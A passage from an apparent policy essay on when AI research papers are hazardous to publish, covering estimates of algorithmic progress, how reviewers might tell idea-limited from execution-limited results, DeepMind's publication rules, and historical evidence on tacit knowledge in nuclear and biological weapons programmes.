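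Later estimates vary widely. A newsletter by the research group Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It warns that if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, people could eventually train one on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

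The newsletter's author, who had worked on the eight-month estimate, also pointed out that such numbers are strange. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's design would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs are not that different. Either a few changes had enormous effects, or much of the gain came from something other than design.

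### Two ideas that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the modern model, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold because the gains partly overlapped.

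Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that they had not tested, the total at this small scale stayed below 100. So they trained both designs at a range of sizes. In each case the loss, above a floor that no model can beat, fell as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a Transformer uses compute $C$, the number of times more compute that an LSTM needs to match it grows as

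$$G(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. An idea like this is *scale-dependent*, meaning that its value depends on the size of the model trained with it.

The second scale-dependent idea was DeepMind's 2022 advice to train smaller models on more text. Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 2023 computing budgets, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and got the following breakdown.

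| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

This changes what the eight-month figure means. If developers had invented nothing after the modern Transformer and had only trained larger versions of it, their efficiency would still have appeared to grow every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with an earlier Transformer of the same design. Some of the progress that looks like a stream of new ideas may come from two old ones whose benefit grew with compute budgets.

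The extrapolation is long, since the LSTM experiments used at least 100,000 times less compute than 2023 budgets, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version. But few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap.

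### Which papers would be hazardous

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, nearly all the progress from research on model design comes from a very small number of papers. A reviewer would need to recognise those few, and small experiments may not help. In training runs of around $10^{20}$ operations, the old and new advice on balancing model size against the amount of training text worked about equally well. The difference became important only in larger runs, and researchers needed a series of expensive runs to find it. Some methods may even improve large models while making small ones worse.

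The Transformer's importance was easier to recognize. Its estimated advantage at 2017 budgets was already about 77-fold, so its authors had good reason to think it important, although they could not have measured how much it would help later.

A paper that describes a scale-dependent idea mainly benefits organisations with large clusters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at $10^{16}$ operations, the decade's algorithmic gain was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to better hardware. Publishing such an idea is therefore hazardous mainly at the frontier.

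Withholding such an idea may not work for long, however. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that these ideas become easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might beat an LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a good one, and researchers could hardly miss a gain that large. In the hazard formula, the chance $a$ of getting the idea anyway would rise as clusters grow. Secrecy would then cause the longest delay for ideas whose benefits appear well beyond current compute budgets, but reviewers are also least likely to recognise those ideas.

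Forethought also suspects that scale matters more than Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts, the design in DeepSeek-V3, as a constant 2-fold gain. Two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, and in both the gain grows with compute.

### Five kinds of progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) sorts improvements in language models into five kinds. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and described himself as far from an expert on the subject, so his numbers are rough guesses. The categories are still useful because some kinds of progress are much easier to convey in a paper than others. The table's last column applies the cases from earlier sections to his list.

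| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate | What a paper can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| The core learning algorithm | The Transformer and the better balance of size and text, then less than 10-fold since 2018 | Most of it |
| Ways to handle long documents | Very important, but he could not put a number on it | Most of it |
| Optimisations for one set-up | Perhaps 20-fold over a rough first version, with a ceiling | Little, if the reader's hardware differs |
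| Better data | Large, but with no overall figure | The recipe, but not always the data |
| Changes that efficiency does not measure, such as human feedback and reasoning | None | Often nearly all of it |

Optimisations take a lot of engineers' time, but Byrnes doubts that they can produce exponential progress. No chip can run above 100 per cent of its peak speed, and no number can take up less than one bit. When a company buys new chips, its engineers have to redo much of the work.

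He thinks this explains some very high estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about 4-fold a year, which would come to 16,000-fold over seven years. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of their peak. It buys more chips, network problems cut this to 40 per cent, and its engineers bring it back up to 60. They may record a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, but the company has only returned to its original efficiency with more chips. Anyone who also counts the new chips has counted the same progress twice.

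If work of this kind, such as DeepSeek's communication code, accounts for most of the gain, a paper passes on little of it to other groups. But many groups own similar chips, so they can reuse optimisations for common hardware. According to Byrnes, one such optimisation, FlashAttention, made some training set-ups three times as fast.

### When the gain comes from data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argued that people often mistake better data for better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold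 increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

The gains were mostly independent of each other, so a reader could benefit from the new data without the new recipe. Together they came to about 1.6-fold a year, well below the nearly 3-fold that Ho and colleagues reported. Patel and Han warned that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. Their experiment was also too small to show the full benefit of a scale-dependent recipe.

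The implications for publication depend on who has the data. All the collections in the experiment were public, so anyone could download them and get the 12-fold gain. Methods for filtering web pages are also easy to copy from a paper that explains them. But companies spend billions of dollars a year on material they don't share, such as worked solutions by lawyers and programmers. A paper can describe this material in full and still give readers almost none of its benefit.

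Competitors may be able to gain some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argued that competitors catch up within months because they can collect these answers through the model's public interface. They cannot collect its training tricks this way. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass much of its reasoning ability to a smaller model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

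Epoch AI's rough guess is that a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute can make up part of the gap by training on the rival's outputs. Copying the rival's ideas helps less, partly because better-equipped laboratories can copy ideas too. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

This may also explain why models trained with little compute have improved so much, even though Gundlach and colleagues found only small gains at that scale. They trained every model from scratch on the same text, whereas Mertens and colleagues studied finished products, many of which were trained on better data or on a larger model's outputs. Much of the 50-fold saving may therefore have reached small developers through datasets and other models' outputs, in which case withholding papers would not have stopped it.

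### What the secret sauce might be

The developer term in Mertens and colleagues' equation combines techniques, datasets, larger models to learn from and good engineering, so it can't be used to work out how much of a company's advantage a rival could copy. A paper would mainly pass on the techniques. Microsoft had one of the largest advantages in the study, and its Phi models are well known for being trained on synthetic text, so much of its advantage may come from data.

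Differences within companies are also large. After adjusting for developer and period, a model from the main developers at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Ideas that the whole company knows can hardly explain this gap by themselves. Some of these models were probably specialised for the kind of question in the exam, and others may have turned out badly.

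The estimates also depend on the exam. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was worth 11 times as much compute instead of 7.5, and the gap was 186 instead of 41. Some developers may have aimed their training at mathematics, which Epoch AI noted can make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

The eight-month estimate also treats all models from the same date as equally advanced apart from their size and data, even though laboratories differ. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and according to Epoch AI the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

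The largest omission is post-training. Ho and colleagues left out chain-of-thought prompting and improved fine-tuning, and Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they did not know how much compute the models used while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

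Yet these are the methods that spread most easily once someone has described them. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30, and that early reasoning models gained about 10-fold on some benchmarks. Those figures are as uncertain as the rest, and reasoning also makes each answer take more compute. Still, a 10-fold gain from one post-training idea would exceed the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found for the whole field's shared progress. Their figures, and the others based on the main training run, probably understate how much a short, easily copied paper can add to AI progress.

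## How a reviewer could tell the two kinds apart

A reviewer has to decide which kind of result a paper contains before there are any citations or copies to count. The reviewer might be a conference referee, a colleague of the authors or a member of a company's publication committee, and usually has little more than the manuscript to work from. There seems to be no standard procedure, but a reviewer could assemble one from published work on computer security, reproducibility and the evaluation of AI agents. Researchers have tested some parts of such a procedure for other purposes, but nobody appears to have tested the whole as a way to judge hazard.

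### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for the American policy research institute RAND, consulted 20 experts on AI and security and listed six properties that vary between algorithmic insights. They designed the list for companies that want to protect secrets, not for peer review, and took no position on which insights a company should share. The table's last column therefore adapts their list to publication decisions.

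| Property | What it covers | What it may tell a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information the insight contains | A few lines of pseudocode suggest an idea-limited result, and tens of thousands of lines of code an execution-limited one |
| Access | How many people in the organisation need it for their work | If many do, it may leak even without a paper |
| Medium | Whether it exists in documents, code, weights or people's heads | A paper cannot pass on the part that exists only in people's heads |
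| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from how the system behaves | If they can, withholding the paper achieves less |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models, hardware and tasks | If it does, more readers have a use for it |
| Shelf life | How long before somebody else finds it or something better replaces it | If this is short, a brief delay may cover most of the period in which it matters |

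Size and medium are the most direct evidence of whether a result is execution-limited. Access, observability and shelf life are more useful for estimating $a$ in the hazard formula, the chance that readers would get the idea anyway.

The same insight often exists in several forms, and each can leak in a different way. A training recipe, for example, may be in a company's code, its internal documents and its engineers' memories. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to match kinds of insight to kinds of protection. A reviewer should likewise judge exactly what the authors plan to release, because a method that few readers could rebuild from the paper may be easy to use once the code is public.

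None of the six properties measures how much an insight matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that an insight's value is not strongly correlated with how easy it is to protect, though they relied on expert opinion and examples rather than measurements. The Transformer's attention mechanism, for instance, is both compact and extremely valuable. A reviewer therefore has to judge ease of use and importance separately.

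### Questions that the manuscript can answer

Five more specific questions would help a reviewer who has only the paper:

1. Does the gain appear in the smallest experiment? If it does, readers can check the idea cheaply before they invest in it.
2. How many lines of code does the method take?
3. Which ablations matter? An *ablation* removes or changes one part of a method to see how much worse the result gets. If one part provides most of the gain, readers can copy that part and ignore the rest.
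4. Does the method run on open weights? If so, somebody else has already paid for the most expensive step.
5. How many groups have the necessary compute, including those that could rent it?

There is some evidence that results are harder to reproduce when they need longer code or more compute. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported trying to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He spent about 20 minutes per paper recording 26 features, then tested which of them were related to success. He succeeded less often with longer programs, which he grouped into up to 500 lines, up to 1,500 lines, and more. He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. He suspected that the available cluster software was not good enough or that papers left out too much about how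 the authors had organised their clusters.

The number of formulas in a paper is a poor guide to how many lines of code its result would take to implement. Papers with more equations per page were harder to reproduce, but this seemed to be because they were harder to read, not because their algorithms were more difficult. Papers with very detailed pseudocode, or none at all, were reproduced more often than papers with terse lists of steps. A reviewer should therefore estimate how long the finished program would be.

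Raff worked alone, chose papers that interested him, and included none published after 2017. When he had failed to implement a method and there was no public code, he had to guess how long the program would have been, and knowing that he had failed may have influenced his guess. The questions about small experiments, ablations and open weights have even less evidence behind them, since they rest on reasoning and individual cases.

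### Giving the paper to an outsider

A more direct test is to ask a capable outsider, or an AI agent, to reproduce the result with a fixed amount of time and computing. At the first stage the outsider gets the goal and whatever is already public. At the second stage the outsider also gets the paper, and at the third the code as well. The score at each stage is the share of the improvement that the outsider recovers:

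$$g = \frac{\text{outsider's result} - \text{old result}}{\text{paper's result} - \text{old result}}$$

Suppose the old method scores 50 on some test, an outsider working from the paper without its code reaches 60, and the paper's own method scores 70. Then $g$, the fraction of the gain that the outsider recovers, is 0.5. The paper's text contributes 10 of the 20 points gained, and the code contributes the other 10.

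| Scores | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| $g_0$ is already high | Readers could get there without the paper |
| $g_0$ is low and $g_1$ is high | The result is idea-limited |
| $g_1$ is low and $g_2$ is high | The code contains the missing know-how, so releasing it would make the result easy to use |
| All three are low | Readers lack compute, data or tacit knowledge, or the result is wrong |

A test with people needs different people for each stage, because a person remembers the earlier stages, whereas an agent can start each one afresh.

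The closest published version is *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025). It is based on a public competition in which contestants train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible on one machine with eight GPUs. In less than a year, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three. Zhao and colleagues gave agents the program behind one record and up to 20 hours to match the next. The agents got either no hint or a hint in the form of pseudocode, a description in words, or a miniature paper. They were scored by the share of the speedup they recovered, which is $g$ with training times in place of scores.

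The best agents recovered less than 20 per cent of the speedup without hints and up to 46 per cent with all three kinds. The form of the hint also mattered. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 per cent from pseudocode and between 12 and 25 per cent from the miniature paper, although both described the same change. DeepSeek's R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to make complicated changes and introduced bugs. A reviewer who tests a paper with an agent too weak to use it can therefore mistake a hazardous paper for a harmless one.

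Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, deleted one or more important functions from the complete code of four papers, then asked agents to fill the gaps, run the experiments and get within 5 per cent of the original results. They removed the papers' numerical results so that agents could not copy them. Agents could often replace a single function without reading the paper, but the paper's text became more important as more code was deleted. A reviewer could use the same method to find out which parts of a program readers need to reproduce the result, and the authors could then consider withholding only those.

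The budget should match the readers who worry the reviewer. A test that allows $1,000 of computing gives some evidence about what ordinary criminals could do, but very little about what a rival laboratory could do. Reviewers should also allow several attempts, since a real attacker can keep trying. In Kim and colleagues' simplest task, GPT-4o succeeded 35 per cent of the time when given one attempt, and at least once in five attempts 48 per cent of the time.

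Zhao and colleagues warned that their agents might have seen some of the record-breaking programs during training, which would inflate the scores. Testing unpublished work avoids this problem because no agent has seen the result.

There is also some evidence from replications by people. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. Poorly documented data hindered replication, but shared code didn't need to be well documented.

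This compares papers that have code with different papers that don't, and authors who share their code might also write clearer papers. Raff's study is evidence against that explanation. He tried to reproduce papers without using their authors' code, and whether the authors had released any made no significant difference to his success, so the code itself probably helped. Gundersen and colleagues also dropped the eight remaining studies because they could not get the data or hardware. Those studies are the most likely to be execution-limited, so the reported success rates describe the easier part of the field.

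The stage with code matters more as more authors share their code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applied Gundersen and colleagues' success rates to papers from each year and estimated that the reproducible share of empirical AI papers rose from 28 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. That estimate depends on rates from just 22 papers.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and DeepSeek-V3

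The table applies the six properties and the five questions to two papers whose later history is known.

| | Chain-of-thought prompting | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Eight worked examples | A complete training system |
| Access | Anyone who writes prompts | Engineers in several specialities |
| Medium | The paper contains all of it | A paper, the company's training software and its engineers' experience |
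| Observability | High, if users can see the working | The released weights reveal the design, but not how to train it efficiently |
| Transferability | Works on many large models and tasks | High for the design, low for code written for one network |
| Shelf life | Others had improved on it within months | Other developers were still reusing parts in 2026 |
| Gain in the smallest experiment? | No, small models got worse | Yes, for some parts |
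| Lines of code | Almost none | Probably tens of thousands |
| Ablations | The working must come before the answer, but its wording hardly matters | The savings come from many parts |
| Runs on open weights? | Yes, if the model is large enough | No, training starts from nothing |
| Who has the compute? | Anyone who can use a large model | Groups with about 2,000 advanced GPUs for eight weeks |
| Verdict | Idea-limited for most readers | Execution-limited for most readers |

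Most of the answers support the verdicts, but those about the smallest experiment would lead a reviewer to the wrong verdict on both papers. Chain-of-thought prompting failed on small models, which would suggest that few readers could use it. DeepSeek tested its 8-bit arithmetic successfully on smaller models, which would suggest that many readers could use its work. A better question is how little a reader could spend to see the gain. In 2022, a reader could see the gain from chain-of-thought prompting for the price of a few hundred requests to a model that OpenAI rented out. Seeing the gain from DeepSeek-V3 as a whole would have cost millions of dollars.

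A single verdict on DeepSeek-V3 also leaves out differences between its parts. The correction for rounding errors is idea-limited for anyone who already trains large models on the same chips, while the communication code is hard even for them to reuse. A reviewer would do better to judge each contribution in a long technical report separately. The decision to also release the model's weights needed its own review.

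No one has run the staged test on either paper. Chain-of-thought prompting would presumably have gone from a low $g_0$ to a high $g_1$, because Wei's co-authors got similar gains when they wrote their own examples. DeepSeek-V3 would have produced low scores on any budget most outsiders could afford.

These verdicts were easy to reach because the outcomes are known. A fair test would have reviewers rate a few hundred unpublished papers, then compare the ratings years later with a record of who had managed to use the results.

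### Hard to reproduce, or wrong?

An outsider may fail to reproduce a result because the work is difficult or because the result is false. A reviewer who mistakes a false result for a difficult one will classify a worthless paper as execution-limited.

Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162, or 63.5 per cent. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. He did not record why he failed on the other 93, but he rarely suspected that the results were false. He remembered unclear notation, missing steps, equations he had to work out himself, and small settings that mattered a great deal.

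Raff's correspondence suggests the same. He wrote to authors about 50 papers and received replies about 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26, but only one of the other 24. Authors with something to hide may be less likely to reply, and a reply may have encouraged Raff to keep trying. Still, many of these papers seem to have lacked information that their authors could supply in an email.

A yes-or-no verdict also depends on when the outsider gives up. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. A follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), proposed measuring how long an implementation takes. Survival analysis, which doctors use to study how long patients live, can include attempts that have not yet succeeded. If an outsider gives up after two weeks, the attempt counts as "more than two weeks", which leaves open whether the paper is wrong.

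Some signs of a false result are visible in the manuscript. In *Nine ways a paper tells you it won’t reproduce*, Vadaliya separated flaws that authors can fix by editing from those that require new experiments. Missing settings, which belong to the first group, make a result harder to repeat but do not make it wrong. The second group includes weak comparisons, a single training run with no measure of chance variation, and *data leakage*, in which information from the test questions gets into the training data. Vadaliya drew on published studies, a small pilot and his experience as a referee, so the list is more a useful guide than a tested instrument.

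Leakage is a particular problem for the staged test. Anyone who reruns the authors' program gets the same inflated score, so $g_2$ is high even though the method does not work. A reviewer who finds a low $g_1$ and a high $g_2$ should check how the authors separated their test data before concluding that the code contains valuable know-how.

### Can experts tell which ideas will work?

A reviewer who correctly judges how easy a result is to use may still not know whether anyone will want it. Experts judge this poorly from a description alone. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed language-model researchers descriptions of two competing methods and asked which had performed better on a set of tests. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority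 vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as chance.

With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The best expert on each topic reached 60 per cent, but Wen and colleagues picked these experts by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates the figure. They also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up related papers. It got 64.4 per cent on the 45 pairs and 77 per cent on a full set of 1,585.

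Ordinary language models did no better than chance in that study, but more recent work suggests that they improve when they can learn from past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings and found that models with access to knowledge from earlier experiments were better at ranking untried changes in the same setting. A company with detailed records of its own experiments might therefore be better than an outside referee at predicting which new ideas are valuable.

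A researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, has used this uncertainty to argue against secrecy. The researcher at first favoured keeping risky ideas secret but came to think that this stops people from finding out whether the ideas are any good. Some of the supposedly dangerous ideas the researcher heard about had been in the literature for years, with mixed results. Scientists also seldom publish failures, so an idea that looks unexplored may be one that several students tried and abandoned. On this view, people should call an idea hazardous only if it has no particular value for safety and they have strong evidence that it improves AI more than a typical conference paper does, works at scale and is not already well known.

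This is a good argument against treating every hunch as a secret. It is weaker against reviewing a finished paper, because a referee can read experimental results and comparisons with other methods, whereas Wen and colleagues' experts had to judge without any results. The manuscript and a literature search will usually show how large the gain is and whether the idea is new.

It is harder to establish whether the method works at scale, since most authors can't afford to test that. A gain in a small experiment sometimes carries over to larger models. Contestants in the GPT-2 speed competition developed Muon, a training algorithm, on a model with 124 million weights, and other researchers later showed that it helped much larger ones. But small experiments can also miss a method's value. DeepMind's advice on balancing model size against the amount of training text made little difference in small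 runs. A reviewer can therefore treat a small-scale gain as evidence that a method may be powerful, but the lack of one is not evidence that the method is harmless.

Another question is whether people will adopt a method, because they ignore many that work. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared referees' scores with authors' own rankings of their submissions. Among papers with similar scores, those that the authors had ranked higher later received significantly more citations. The authors' rankings also identified the most cited papers, which the referees' scores did not. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, and especially of misuse, since a fraudster who adopts a method does not cite it.

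### What authors say and what reviewers learn

Authors therefore seem to know better than referees which of their papers will matter, but they have reasons to understate the hazard. They want to publish, so they may exaggerate how hard a method is to use or how soon someone else would have found it. A reviewer can compare their answers with the rest of the manuscript. If they advertise a method in the abstract as simple, cheap and general, they can't also say that hardly anyone could misuse it. It may also help to ask them to rank their papers by importance before anyone mentions hazard.

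Companies may have the opposite incentive. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, one critic of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 suggested the decision might be a disingenuous media strategy to create hype. Calling a result dangerous can also give a company a respectable excuse for keeping a commercial advantage. A reviewer from outside the company would have less reason to accept either kind of exaggeration.

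But each additional reviewer learns the idea, and some reviewers work for competitors. Reading the manuscript is enough to use an idea-limited result, whereas reviewers gain much less from an execution-limited one. Idea-limited papers, which most need careful review, are therefore also the riskiest to send to many people.

In one of RAND's scenarios, a researcher at an imaginary AI company needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. The team that owns the recipe sends her a summary that answers her question and leaves out the recipe. Authors could do the same at the start of a review by reporting the length of the code, the compute needed, the size of the gain and the smallest experiment in which it appeared. A reviewer could make a first judgement from those facts without learning the method, but would have to trust the authors' description, so a second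 person would still need to read the paper.

The staged test has the same problem. A human outsider who succeeds has learned the method, and running an agent on another company's computers means sending the manuscript to that company. An agent running on the reviewer's own machines avoids this but may be less capable.

### How publication review works now

Existing review processes cover only some of these questions. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors about possible harms and lets referees send a paper to separate ethics reviewers. This process draws attention to the harm a method might do if misused, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how many people could carry the method out.

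Reproducibility reviews come closer to such an estimate, though they are meant to make papers easier to repeat. *Position* (2026) describes four measures at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*: checklists, structured abstracts, badges for sharing code or data, and reports by people who try to reproduce published work. The badges and reports record much of what a hazard reviewer wants to know. But the reports come too late to affect publication, so a journal would have to commission some of them earlier.

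Google said in 2019 that it reviewed its research for potential abuse before release. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote its main factors as the scale of benefits and harms, the "nature and uniqueness" of the work, and the options for reducing the risk. Uniqueness is similar to counterfactual possession. The quoted factors do not explicitly include the skills and resources someone would need, though Whittlestone and Ovadya considered these an important influence on the chance of serious harm.

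More recent rules at Google DeepMind have a different purpose. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that, to stop competitors from benefiting, the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. In an extract in *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (Slashdot, 2025), one of them could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers for general use now. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to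 preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

A review concerned with competitors can misjudge the risk of misuse. Almost any good training method is idea-limited for DeepMind's main competitors, so a committee worried about them would hold back a method that only five companies could use. The same committee might approve a trick that helps thousands of scammers but no competitor. The Financial Times also reported that it had become harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in Google's products, which may be the work defenders need most.

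Strict review may also make it harder to hire researchers. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where technical staff work, found that DeepMind's share of hiring for research and advanced engineering jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. Current and former staff told Nolan that people had also left for higher pay, for shares in companies that had yet to go public, and because morale at Google was falling.

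## How engineering know-how spreads between people and organisations

Researchers who leave a company take their know-how with them, even if the company has published nothing. If know-how spreads only this way, a group that cannot hire the right people may never be able to use an execution-limited result. But if it also spreads through documents and software, each release makes such results easier to use.

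### Nuclear weapons designers

The best historical evidence that know-how is a real barrier comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and studied how other countries had acquired such weapons. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be "uninvented". The physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to reinvent much of the other knowledge required.

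The designers had written knowledge, including computer programs of up to a million lines, but someone still had to judge which parts of a program to trust. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosion came within 25 per cent of it. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer counted about 50 good ones in the United States in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

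Even the people who founded Los Alamos underestimated the practical work. The first plan called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that had looked simple at first.

Other countries found it hard to copy the result. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of an American bomb, but the Soviet team still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. The team's leader asked for 70 people, turned out to need many times that number, and later said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain also set out to copy the American design, with help from scientists who had worked on it, and took about five years.

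These delays partly reflect the Soviet Union's need to build a nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, so they do not measure know-how alone. Livermore seems a cleaner test, though an imperfect one. Its staff could read the Los Alamos documents, but few had designed a weapon before, and the laboratory's first two tests failed. Inexperience may not be the only reason, because Livermore was deliberately trying new designs instead of copying the old ones.

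MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves had doubts about the argument. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave the designers a reason to make their judgement sound indispensable. The designers also worked on highly refined weapons, and simpler ones tolerate more error. The first test in each foreign programme seems to have succeeded, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research ruled out somebody building a crude device reasonably quickly.

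Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, drew a more modest conclusion from much the same history. A programme without the know-how will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it probably won't stop. This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it fits Cottier's estimate that a larger budget can make up for some missing experience.

### Biological weapons programmes

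Studies of state biological programmes reach a similar conclusion. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) used the American and Soviet programmes to argue that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, found that the work took more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure.

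Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later wrote a book comparing five weapons programmes, run by the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Only the US and Soviet programmes succeeded by her definition, which requires a weapon able to cause mass casualties. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discussed the book with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. Egert noted that both superpowers suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites, and that the cult lost know-how when it moved its operations.

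She attributes much of this to organisation. Written protocols are incomplete, scientists rarely record the changes they make to them, and people learn those changes by working together. Secrecy makes this harder, so a clandestine group may struggle to use even the documents it has. She also points out that living organisms change and are sensitive to handling, which makes the work she studies harder than most engineering.

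Her book also disputes the idea that new equipment steadily removes the need for skill. In a 2024 George Mason University podcast, she argued that new tools, including AI, create problems that require new kinds of expertise to solve.

One reviewer asked why governments should not let hostile groups waste their money on something so difficult. She answered that two countries had succeeded, and that whether it is achievable may depend on the context. So even a leading advocate of the know-how barrier does not think that relying on the barrier is safe.

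### Breaking know-how into parts

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, argues that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. It divides a technical project into the separate things a person must be able to do, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. If someone can explain each part in words, little of the know-how is still tacit, and a language model may be able to supply the explanation.

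As evidence, they cite a Norwegian extremist who had no scientific training but made explosives using information from the internet. They also cite conversations with three AI models from 2024, which they judged to have given accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task.

The Norwegian case supports the narrower claim that a determined person can acquire know-how without a teacher. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of the paper from the University of Virginia, the man's notes show that following written instructions was not enough. He had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong, so the case does not suggest that his sources already contained the know-how. His is also a single case that came to attention because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. The conversations show that the models could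 give good instructions, but not that a novice could carry them out.

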